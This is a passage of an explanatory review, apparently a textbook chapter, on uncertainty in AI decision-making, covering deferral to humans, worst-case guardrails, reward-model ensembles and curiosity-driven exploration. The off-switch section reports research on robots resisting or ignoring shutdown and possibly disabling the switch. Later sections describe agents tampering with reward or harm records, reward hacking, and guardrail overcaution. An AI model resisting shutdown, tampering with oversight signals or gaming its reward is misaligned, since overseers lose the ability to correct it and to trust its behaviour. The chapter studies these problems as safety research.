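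Franc and Paplham tested the rules on simulated data from cubic curves with known noise, averaging the results over 3,000 trials. The epistemic rule had the lowest regret at every size of training set. With few examples, it performed almost the same as the rule based on total uncertainty, because most of the total came from missing knowledge. With many examples, the total mostly reflected noise and predicted regret poorly. The epistemic rule is designed to minimise regret, and the model was given the exact noise level, so the result confirms the theory but doesn't show that the rule would work with a neural network.

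Minimising regret isn't always the right goal. A medical system that guesses on fair-coin cases has no regret, because no predictor could do better, but it will be wrong half the time. Patients are better off with a harmless alternative if one is available. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) treats Chow's task and the regret task as the two ends of a family of tasks that weight aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differently. The best uncertainty score and the ranking of methods both change from task to task.

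### What the human knows

The regret rule compares the learner with someone who knows the process perfectly but can't foresee the outcome. Real humans may know more than that or less. In the following four cases, a model that has never seen the trick coin's face gives heads a 50% chance, and the human either has useful information or has none:

| Case | Model's uncertainty | Human's chance of being right | Gain from asking |
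|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, not yet tossed | Aleatoric | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fair coin, tossed and covered, human has peeked | Aleatoric | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trick coin, human has seen its face | Epistemic | 1 | 0.5 |
| Trick coin, human has not seen its face | Epistemic | 0.5 | 0 |

The usual estimates would count all of the uncertainty about the covered coin as aleatoric, because no number of past tosses would help the model predict the outcome. One could still argue that the uncertainty is epistemic, since the outcome already exists. A robot that asked only when its epistemic estimate was high would fail to ask in the second case and ask needlessly in the fourth.

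The second case is common in medicine, where a doctor can talk to the patient and an algorithm often has only the record. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) describes an outcome that depends partly on features available to the algorithm and partly on features only the human can observe. The algorithm can't distinguish the effect of the hidden features from noise, and more training data of the same kind won't reduce that noise. The human may still predict worse overall, for example because she combines the information badly.

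Their test checks for such hidden information without comparing accuracy. It pairs cases with nearly identical recorded features, then randomly swaps the expert's decisions within the pairs many times. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all the swapped versions, the expert must be using information missing from the record. They applied the test to emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score based on nine inputs was arguably more accurate than the physicians, but the test gave strong evidence that the physicians' decisions contained information missing from those inputs. Asking a physician could therefore help in this group of patients, though the test doesn't identify the patients for whom the physician's answer would be better.

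In other cases the human also lacks the knowledge the model needs. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the hypothetical example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is very inaccurate on a type that lacks pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising this type, the model should make the prediction itself. The model's uncertainty may be epistemic, and a large set of labelled images might remove it, but asking this doctor would not.

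### Learning to defer

Madras and colleagues address both problems by having the model learn when to pass a decision to a human. In ordinary rejection learning, the system's loss is the model's error when the model answers and a fixed penalty when it rejects. *Learning to defer* replaces the fixed penalty with the human's error on that case. The two methods are equivalent if the human's expected error is always the same, so Chow's setting is a special case. Madras and colleagues tested the method on partly simulated data with an accurate human, one biased against a group, and one unreliable on some groups. Deferring models improved the accuracy or fairness of the combined system, even when the human was biased or unreliable.

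Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when all errors cost the same. For an input x, the system should defer if:

probability of the model's most likely class ≤ probability that the expert is right, given x

This is the condition from the box example, where the owner had to be right more often than the robot. It compares the human's chance of being right with the system's, whatever the source of the uncertainty. A model that is 80% sure should defer to an expert who is right 85% of the time on similar cases, but a model that is only 55% sure should answer if the expert would be right 50% of the time. The rule also gives the correct answer for all four coins, provided the system can tell what the human has seen. In the cases with no gain, the two chances are equal and either choice is fine.

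Mozannar and Sontag train such a system by adding one output, "defer", to an ordinary classifier. Each training example has a correct label and the expert's answer. Training always rewards the output for the correct label, and also rewards "defer" when the expert was right. The network therefore learns how often the expert is right on different inputs, without estimating a posterior or training an ensemble. It can also use information that only the expert has, as long as the cases where that information tends to help can be predicted from the inputs.

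Training the classifier and the deferral rule together helps when the classifier is too simple to handle every case. Mozannar and Sontag give an artificial example in which the data fall into two groups and the expert is always right about the larger one. A simple classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and does badly on each. Joint training lets the classifier concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert.

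More recent work keeps this comparison between model and expert. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) recommends deferring when a label is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert, because ambiguity alone doesn't show that the expert would do better. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) includes a fee for each consultation, so consulting is worthwhile if it is expected to reduce the loss by more than the fee. In the standard setup it describes, the system has to use the expert's answer unchanged. Under that restriction, a system choosing between the risk score and the emergency physicians might rarely consult the physicians, and would then lose the extra information in their decisions.

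Learning to defer avoids having to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, but it needs records of the human's answers. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, object that existing methods require many examples labelled by every expert, and a lot of computation to retrain when the experts change. Their method finds the labels that remain plausible for an input and picks the expert who is best at telling those labels apart. It cut the number of labels needed from each expert by up to 91.3% while maintaining accuracy when data were scarce. With several experts, the system also has to learn whom to trust. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, show that learning this can seriously degrade the classifier, and propose a training method that picks one reliable expert for each example.

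A more serious limitation for safety is that learning to defer relies on learned estimates of how likely the model and the expert are to be right. Past cases can inform these estimates for similar inputs, but on an unfamiliar input both estimates may be wrong, leaving the system with epistemic uncertainty about which of the two to trust. Learning to defer removes the need to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty on familiar cases, but an independent sign of missing knowledge could still be useful on new ones.

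A language model's own chance of success is also hard to estimate when it works as an agent over many steps. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over all steps could hide overconfidence late in a task. They argue that the decision to step in should depend on whether changing the agent's behaviour now would alter the outcome, not only on how likely the task is to fail. An agent waiting for an unreliable website may be very uncertain but have nothing useful to ask.

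### Deference in a system that keeps learning

The off-switch result also depends on the robot's goal and initial beliefs. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the result applies only to an agent that is already trying to optimise the human's utility, and how to build such an agent is an open problem. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if the goal contains a mistake. In his game, the human's preferences depend on a number that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The robot has epistemic uncertainty about this number but none about its reward formula, which has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. When the number is 1, the faulty robot expects a reward of 54 from an action that loses the human 50. It ignores an order to shut down because the action looks good to it whichever value the number has. This happens 5% of the time and lowers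 the human's expected value by 2.5, while the most she can ever gain is 2. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can achieve an expected value of 0.9, unless the robot finds a way to avoid the situation in which she can give the order.

Even without a programming mistake, the incentive to defer may fade as the robot learns. In the box example, the value of asking an owner who is always right falls from 0.4 to 0.01 once the robot is 99% sure, and asking an owner who is wrong 5% of the time then does more harm than good. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls this the problem of *updated deference*. He argues that a capable system would do better by avoiding shutdown, learning what it can from people and then acting alone, and that a system that foresaw this would resist shutdown from the start. Any doubt it could never resolve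 would affect its choices only through the average, as in the raffle. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) contains a reply from Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game. He says that the robot will choose to wait unless it is already certain what the human will decide, and that it could become certain of a terrible goal only if its initial beliefs had ruled out the truth. Yudkowsky answers that a robot may stop investigating before it is certain, because more information is no longer worth gathering, and that its best estimate may still be far from what people value. They disagree mainly about whether the robot could end up with a wrong model of human values that it cannot correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede part of the objection. Their proof treats the human's use of the switch as the only source of information about U, and a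 robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn and then decide. Russell's reply therefore works for a robot that considers the true goal possible and can learn about it only by waiting for the human, but a robot that can learn in other ways may have no lasting reason to defer.

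## Refusal: acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

A system that has nobody to ask can still refuse to act. Under Chow's rule, it refuses when its predictive distribution is too uncertain. But that distribution is an average over hypotheses, so a few that predict disaster can have little effect on it. Some researchers therefore propose a more cautious rule, in which the system works out the consequences of an action under every hypothesis that remains plausible and judges the action by the worst result.

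### Two drugs with the same forecast

Suppose a hospital's recommendation system can choose between an old drug and a new one. After decades of prescriptions, every hypothesis the system still holds puts the old drug's rate of severe reactions at 1%. The new drug has only a short record, and the system gives 1% weight to the hypothesis that the drug harms every patient and 99% to hypotheses that it harms nobody. The system therefore predicts a 1% chance that either drug would harm a given patient, with a total uncertainty of 0.081 bits. That uncertainty is entirely aleatoric for the old drug and entirely epistemic for the new one.

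If the system refuses any drug with a forecast risk above 5%, it allows both drugs. If it instead applies the 5% limit to the risk under the worst plausible hypothesis, it allows the old drug, whose worst-case risk is 1%, and refuses the new one, whose worst-case risk is 100%. This assumes that a hypothesis with a weight of 1% counts as plausible.

The difference between the drugs becomes visible when 100 patients take them:

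| | Old drug | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one severe reaction | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of 100 severe reactions | practically 0 | 1% |
| Expected number of severe reactions | 1 | 1 |

Reactions to the old drug are independent, so the chance that none of the 100 patients has one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With the new drug, either all 100 patients react or none do. A hospital that wanted the best chance of harming nobody would choose the new drug, but one following a worst-case rule would choose the old drug to avoid a mass poisoning.

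### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that follows such a rule. Its hypotheses are *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from any sequence of actions. The agent adds world-models to a set in descending order of posterior weight until their combined weight exceeds a chosen fraction β. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest expected reward across the world-models in the set, and the agent follows the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

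For example, a delivery robot can cross an old bridge or take a detour:

| World-model | Weight | Value of the bridge | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge is clear | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bridge is congested | 0.07 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Bridge collapses | 0.03 | 0 | 0.5 |

The average value of the bridge is 0.866, so an ordinary Bayesian robot crosses. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic robot considers only the first two world-models, which together have a weight of 0.97. The bridge is worth at least 0.8 under both, so the pessimistic robot crosses too. With β = 0.98, it also considers the world-model in which the bridge collapses, so the pessimistic value of the bridge falls to 0 and the robot takes the detour.

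The agent takes the worst case over world-models but averages over the noise within each one, so the rule relies on the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Cohen and Hutter contrast this rule with Heger's 1994 method, which maximises the worst possible return even when the environment's probabilities are known. That method would treat the two drugs alike, since the worst outcome of either is a severe reaction. According to Cohen and Hutter, Gaskett found in 2003 that pessimism this extreme did more harm than good.

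An agent that avoids novelty needs some other way to learn, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, the agent learns to take the larger reward more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

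Their main safety result concerns an event E that has never happened before. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, over its whole lifetime, is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior weight of the true world-model, and cw is the prior weight of a "doom" version of it, which makes identical predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

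The two models agree about everything before E, so no earlier observation can change the ratio of their weights. The true model's weight is unlikely to fall far below its starting value. So if β is close enough to 1, the doom version stays in the set as long as E has not happened. Any action that causes E then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or, if every option is worth zero, calls the mentor.

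The bound can require extreme pessimism. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.001 and the doom version has a hundredth of that. To keep the chance of failure at 5% or less, β must be at least 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. If its weight reached 0.5, β = 0.99975 would be enough.

This result is attractive because the designers don't have to describe the event they fear, or even recognise it when it happens. But the argument applies equally to a catastrophe and to an unprecedented medical breakthrough. The doom model is in the set because the class of world-models contains it, not because anyone has evidence that E is dangerous. The uncertainty is epistemic, but the agent can't reduce it safely, since only observing what happens after E would separate the two models, and that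 requires someone to take the risk.

The proof assumes that the true environment is among the agent's world-models, that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum, and that E is simple enough for the model class to include its doom version. Protection against a catastrophe also requires a mentor who won't cause it. Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent, because calculating the posterior is tractable only when the world-models are very simple.

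### Harm bounds for a guardrail

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply a similar rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) to a *guardrail*, a check that accepts or rejects the actions another AI system proposes. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member's theory is correct, but nobody knows whose. If the committee averages its estimates of harm, a correct warning from one member may have little effect. The highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one, so a guardrail that uses it will never underestimate the risk.

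Real hypotheses are not equally plausible, so the guardrail has to weigh them. The simplest version assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed process. It multiplies each hypothesis's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that hypothesis, finds the hypothesis with the largest product, and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as its estimate. After enough observations, the estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

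The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, and with too few, the rule can refuse a drug but allow it when the forecast risk is higher. For the new drug, the harmless hypotheses all have a product of 0 and the alarming one has a product of 0.01, so the guardrail adopts the alarming hypothesis's estimate of 100% and refuses the drug. Now suppose a single hypothesis holds the other 99% of the weight and predicts a 2% reaction rate instead of zero. Its product is 0.0198, so the guardrail adopts 2% and allows the drug, although the forecast risk has risen from 1% to almost 3%.

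An agent that learns as it acts changes the data it will see, so its observations are not independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues define a set of hypotheses much like Cohen and Hutter's. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all heavier hypotheses. The guardrail's estimate is the highest probability of harm given by any hypothesis in the set. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate is never below the true probability of harm for any action.

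Whether the guardrail refuses the new drug depends on α and on how the weight is divided among the harmless hypotheses. If one harmless hypothesis has all 99%, the set includes the alarming one only when α is 0.01 or less, and Cohen and Hutter's agent considers it only when β is at least 0.99. If 990 harmless hypotheses have 0.1% each, the alarming one has the most weight, and both methods include it at any setting. The evidence and the forecast could be the same in both cases. A designer who splits one hypothesis into many slightly different versions can therefore change a worst-case rule's decision without changing the average.

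Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a small simulated game. At each step, an agent chooses among ten actions, whose average rewards depend on a hidden string of ten binary digits. Each of the 1,024 possible strings is a hypothesis. All are equally likely at the start, and there are few enough to calculate the posterior exactly. Each reward includes random noise. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the episode, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. The results are averages over 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each.

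When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent seldom died but earned little reward. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the ordinary average over hypotheses, sometimes worse on both reward and deaths and sometimes better on both. The experiment therefore shows no consistent practical advantage for the worst case over the average. For the formal guarantee to hold with 95% probability, α must be below about 0.00005, because each hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1,024.

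Even a guardrail given the true hypothesis allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10% risk of death per action. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent taking 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, would die in 93% of episodes. Small aleatoric risks accumulate even when the risk of each action is known exactly, just as 100 doses of the old drug will probably harm someone.

The two papers also suggest that a cautious set could discourage an agent from tampering with the signals people use to control it. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent that can't tell whether its reward measures its operators' satisfaction or the number someone types at a keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that keeps both hypotheses would expect little reward from doing so, because the operators would be unhappy and the first hypothesis would then predict a low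 reward. They offer this only as an informal argument and advise readers to demand more rigour from such reassurances. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pair of hypotheses, one about actual harm and one about recorded harm. The records can't distinguish the two until the recording process fails. With a small enough α, both hypotheses will very probably stay in the set until then, and if the one about actual harm treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can reject the first attempt.

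The first open problem they list is overcaution, because a simple hypothesis that fits all the data may still predict harm from harmless actions. A guardrail for a real system would also have to approximate the posterior with a neural network, and search for the plausible hypothesis that gives the highest probability of harm each time the agent proposed an action. The agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

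### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is a proposed system that predicts and explains the world without pursuing goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the design, including a training objective independent of the system's interactions with the real world. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop a formal safety argument for the design's central component, a predictor that approximates a Bayesian posterior over causal models of the world. They expect limited data and computing power to leave several theories competitive, so the predictor should spread its belief over them instead of committing to one.

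The predictor can serve as a guardrail for its own answers or for another system's actions. It estimates the probability p of harm in two cases, one where the system gives the answer and one where it withholds it. It converts both estimates to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and blocks the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds by at least a set limit. Suppose the patient has a 0.1% risk of a severe reaction if neither drug is recommended, and recommending either one raises the predicted risk to 1%. The log-odds rise by about 2.3, so a limit of 2 would block both recommendations and a limit of 3 would allow both.

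This guardrail treats the drugs alike because it averages over hypotheses, whereas the 2024 guardrails use the most alarming hypothesis. A dangerous hypothesis still raises the estimate, but only in proportion to its weight. Averaging makes the guardrail less likely to block an action because of one far-fetched theory, but it also makes the guardrail depend more on the weights being right.

The paper does define a property called *epistemic caution*, but it concerns the predictor's overconfidence. With a tolerance of 0.1, the predictor fails if it puts the chance of harm below 5% when the exact posterior puts it above 10%, or makes the corresponding mistake near 100%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues, assuming the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it will face. Even then, it may be overconfident on rare questions.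 An epistemically cautious predictor could estimate a 1% risk for each drug, since that is the exact posterior probability.

The paper presents no implementation or experiment. Its safety argument measures safety against the posterior, not the true state of the world, and the posterior may be wrong if the data are insufficient or the prior is bad. The argument also requires the set of causal models to include a correct one, and it leaves open whether the available data are enough to identify the relevant hazards. It treats withholding an answer as the safe default, which may be wrong in an emergency. Many answers that each pass the guardrail could together create an unacceptable risk, so someone has to assess the deployment as a whole separately.

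### The expected-utility objection

The case for treating the drugs differently is weakest when only one patient will be treated. If a severe reaction causes harm L, the expected harm is 0.01 × L with either drug. Standard decision theory compares options by their expected utility, which depends only on the possible outcomes and their probabilities. By that standard the drugs are equally good, and if the new one cures slightly more patients, it is the better choice. Following a worst-case rule would give up that benefit without making a severe reaction any less likely.

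One reply appeals to *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's classic 1961 example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, as if the chance of black were below one third. The same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if the chance of black were above one third, so no single probability for black fits both choices.

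Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that such choices can still follow a coherent rule. In their theory, a person has a set of probability distributions and rates each bet by its lowest expected utility in the set. If the urn could contain any number of black balls from 0 to 60, a bet on black has a worst-case chance of 0, while a bet on red has a chance of one third. In the second pair of bets, "red or yellow" has a worst-case chance of one third, while "black or yellow" has a chance of two thirds. The rule therefore produces both common choices.

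This makes worst-case reasoning coherent, but doesn't show that a safety system should use it. Ellsberg's gamblers have no probabilities for the mixtures of balls, whereas the hospital's system has already given the alarming hypothesis a weight of 1%. If that weight is trustworthy, the system has no reason to ignore it. Ambiguity aversion supports the worst-case rule much better when the weights are little more than guesses. If the right weight for the alarming hypothesis were 10%, the forecast risk would be ten times too low, but a rule that keeps the hypothesis in its set would lead to the same decision at either weight.

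The other reply is that an AI system rarely makes a decision only once. Many copies may run at the same time, and a false belief will lead all of them to the same mistake. If 100 simultaneous severe reactions are more than 100 times as bad as one, for example because a hospital can treat only a few emergencies at once, the drugs no longer have the same expected harm. If harm grows with the square of the number of severe reactions, the expected harm for 100 patients is 1.99 for the old drug and 100 for the new one.

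This reply works within expected-utility theory, without a worst-case rule. But the system must know that the harms from the new drug would occur together, which the forecast for a single patient doesn't show. The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty therefore matters for decisions about large deployments even if the system weighs its hypotheses by their probability.

The correlation can also make the new drug the safer choice if the doctors treat one patient at a time and stop at the first severe reaction. The expected number of reactions over a planned 100 patients then falls from 1 to 0.01 for the new drug, because the first patient shows whether it is harmful. For the old drug it falls only to 0.63. Refusing the new drug outright makes more sense when the harm is delayed, when all the patients must receive it at once, or when a single failure would be catastrophic.

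### Reward-model ensembles

Worst-case rules can be tested in language-model training. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. If this training goes too far, the language model learns to give answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes, and the scores keep rising while the answers get worse. This problem is known as overoptimisation or reward hacking. A cautious alternative is to train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores, so that an answer gains nothing by exploiting a mistake in only one of them.

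Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, so that they could see when the training scores diverged from real quality, and added 25% noise to the preference labels. One method used the lowest score in the ensemble, and another took the average score and subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the models. When the system picked the best-scoring of many sampled answers, these methods practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, the methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving too far from the original language model prevented it without reducing performance.

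Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion the same year in *Helping or Herding?*. They compared ensembles of reward models that differed only in the random seed for their final stage of training with ensembles whose members had also been pretrained separately. The separately pretrained ensembles generalised better, and both kinds outperformed single reward models. But neither eliminated reward hacking, because sometimes all the members made similar mistakes. If every reward model overvalues the same feature of an answer, even the lowest score is too high. Bengio and colleagues' upper bound on harm is guaranteed only because one member of their committee is right, and an ensemble of similarly trained networks may have no such member.

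## Exploration: seeking what can be learned and avoiding what can harm

A pessimistic agent learns about a risky action only if a mentor tries it first. An exploring agent tries the action itself, and may accept a worse result now to make better choices later. This helps only if the agent can learn something from the action, which depends on epistemic uncertainty.

### A bandit with two arms

In the simplest model of this trade-off, the *bandit*, an agent repeatedly chooses which of several slot-machine arms to pull. Suppose the agent has two pulls. Arm A pays 1 with a known probability of 0.5 and otherwise pays nothing. Arm B also pays 1 or nothing, but its probability of paying is unknown, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The first pull of either arm pays 0.5 on average, and the total uncertainty about its result is one bit.

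An agent that starts with A learns nothing, so its second pull is also worth 0.5 and it can expect 1.0 in total. An agent that starts with B can use the result. By Bayes' rule, the estimated probability that B pays rises to 2/3 after a payout and falls to 1/3 after a blank. The agent pulls B again in the first case and switches to A in the second, so it can expect:

0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.083

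The extra 0.083 is the value of the information from the first pull. That information can justify accepting a slightly lower expected reward on the first pull. If A's known probability of reward were 0.55, B would be the worse arm for a single pull, but starting with B would still yield an average of 1.108 over two pulls, against 1.1 from A alone. With three pulls and the original arms, the gain from exploring doubles to 0.167 because the agent has longer to use what it learns.

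Total uncertainty is a poor basis for choosing what to explore. After one pull of B, the entropy of the forecast for B falls to 0.918 bits whatever the result, while the entropy for A is still 1 bit. An agent that always picked the less predictable arm would therefore switch to A and never return to B. Epistemic uncertainty is zero for A, and for B it falls from 0.279 to 0.197 bits after the first pull. An agent that used only epistemic uncertainty would keep pulling B, even after a long run of blanks, so exploring agents usually combine epistemic uncertainty with the task reward.

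### The noisy-television problem

The exact Bayesian calculation is infeasible in a video game or a robot's surroundings. Engineers instead use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. This is slow when rewards are rare, as in a maze where the agent is rewarded only at the exit. A common remedy is an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent generates itself and adds to the reward from the task.

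One popular intrinsic reward is prediction error. The agent trains a network to predict what it will observe next and gets more reward the further off the prediction is. Its predictions are usually poor in places it has rarely visited, so it goes there, learns to predict what it observes, and moves on once the reward fades.

If the outcome is random, however, the reward doesn't fade. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss. An agent rewarded for its prediction error could watch television static and collect reward indefinitely. Researchers call this the *noisy-television problem* and have known about it since the early 1990s. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) trace it to confusing errors that reflect epistemic uncertainty with those that reflect aleatoric uncertainty.

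Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested the thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They first trained agents rewarded only for prediction error in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games. One version scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, although it never received the game score as a reward. None of the games produced the television problem, so the researchers built an environment to produce it.

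The researchers used a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it. Without an intrinsic reward, the agent never found the goal, but with one it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after much longer training.

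Burda and colleagues add that a process can trap an agent without being random. A weak learning algorithm, an overly simple model class, or an incomplete view of the surroundings can make predictable events look like noise. For example, a person who can see the broadcasting schedule would find the television much less surprising.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a permanent bonus can also distort the behavior the agent finally learns. Suppose a third arm always pays 0.6, and the agent scores each arm by adding the total variance of its payout to its average payout. The fair arm A scores 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the steady arm scores 0.6, so the agent prefers A forever and loses 0.1 per pull on average. A bonus for epistemic uncertainty would be zero for both arms, so the agent would correctly choose the steady arm.

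### Curiosity by disagreement

One solution is to reward ensemble disagreement instead of error. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) trained five networks to predict features of the next observation, each from a different starting point and a different random sample of the agent's experience. The intrinsic reward was the variance of their predictions. In an unexplored place, the networks have little data and their predictions differ. Their predictions also differ at first in front of a television, but because each network is trained to minimise squared error, with enough data they all learn to predict the average features. Those predictions are still wrong, but they no longer differ, so the reward disappears.

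To check this, Pathak and colleagues built a small test from images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by another 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. After many examples, a reward for prediction error was still much higher for the 1s, but disagreement had fallen almost to zero for both. In the maze with the television, agents that sought disagreement learned faster than agents that sought prediction error, and without the television the two performed about the same. Agents that sought disagreement also did better in Atari games where the simulator repeated the agent's previous action half the time instead of carrying out the new one. A version that used dropout instead of an ensemble did worse.

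The researchers also let a real robot arm explore a table holding three objects. After 700 interactions, about 67% of the actions chosen by the agent trained on disagreement touched objects it had not encountered in training, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent trained on prediction error. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the researchers could optimise disagreement directly but had to train the prediction-error agent with a slower trial-and-error method.

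*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) instead estimates the noise. Like Kendall and Gal's network, its network has one output for the next observation and another for that observation's expected variance. The intrinsic reward is the squared prediction error minus a multiple of the expected variance. Once the network has learned the odds of a fair coin, the reward with a multiple of 1 is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

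They tested the method in simple grid worlds with four or six rooms, where one action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. With this action available, an agent that sought raw prediction error visited far fewer places, while one that subtracted the noise visited almost as many as before. They then added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the game screen with random photographs, and subtracting the noise again helped greatly. The photographs also trapped agents that used *random network distillation*, which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network. That output contains no noise, but each new photograph gives the agent something new to predict.

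When the researchers later added ensemble disagreement to the comparison, it resisted distraction by the television in the grid world but not in the two video games. They suggest that ensembles stop giving good estimates of epistemic uncertainty when the television shows too many different pictures. Five networks may agree after seeing enough of them, but reaching that point can take most of an agent's limited training time.

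Subtracting noise also has weaknesses. One setting controls how readily the network attributes errors to noise. In the grid world with the television, raising it from 0.1 to 1 reduced the number of new states visited from 92 to 5. Without a television, the agent still visited 85 at the higher setting. Mavor-Parker and colleagues also caution that noise estimates can be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, which an exploring agent seeks out.

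The Atari game Bank Heist contains a natural version of the trap. The getaway car can leave the maze and re-enter it, which moves the banks to random places, and it can drop dynamite that explodes at unpredictable times. An agent trained on prediction error did both over and over. New banks sometimes appeared underneath the car, so the agent's score rose even as the average share of the maze it crossed fell. An agent that subtracted the noise covered more of the maze but scored worse. A high score is therefore not always evidence of good exploration.

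### Rewarding progress

More recent work tries to avoid estimating either kind of uncertainty. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) rewards an agent for improving its predictions. A second network learns how large the errors were before the latest update, and the intrinsic reward is the logarithm of that expected error minus the logarithm of the current error. The agent gets no reward for watching static because its predictions never improve. The paper proves, under simplifying assumptions including Gaussian noise, that the reward is zero exactly when the model has gained no information.

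On the handwritten digits, this reward fell to zero for both kinds of transition after about 150 steps. Subtracting the noise took about 400 steps, and for part of that time it favoured the random transitions. Hou and colleagues also used a simulated car in a valley, with an extra control that froze the car and replaced its readings with random numbers. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited, averaged over five runs:

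| Intrinsic reward | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Disagreement explored the most without noise, but adding noise cut its coverage by a third. Learning progress lost much less and led by six points in the noisy version, but that lead is uncertain because its results there varied by about 15 points between runs. The method designed to subtract noise lost 60% of its coverage. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

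Researchers still use ensemble disagreement despite these results. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses it to train a driving model before giving the model a task. Several small networks predict the model's next internal state, and the car earns reward for going where their predictions differ. Disagreement has a safety advantage over learning progress because an agent can calculate it for an action before taking it, whereas learning progress compares errors on outcomes the agent has already seen.

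### Choosing which data to label

Pathak and colleagues took the idea of disagreement from *active learning*, in which a learner chooses which examples a human labels. Selecting by total entropy can waste labels on photographs that could show either of two similar dog breeds. These are like arm A, because their labels teach the learner little about other photographs. The BALD score measures only the epistemic part of that entropy, so selecting by it favours clear photographs of a breed the learner hardly knows, which are like arm B.

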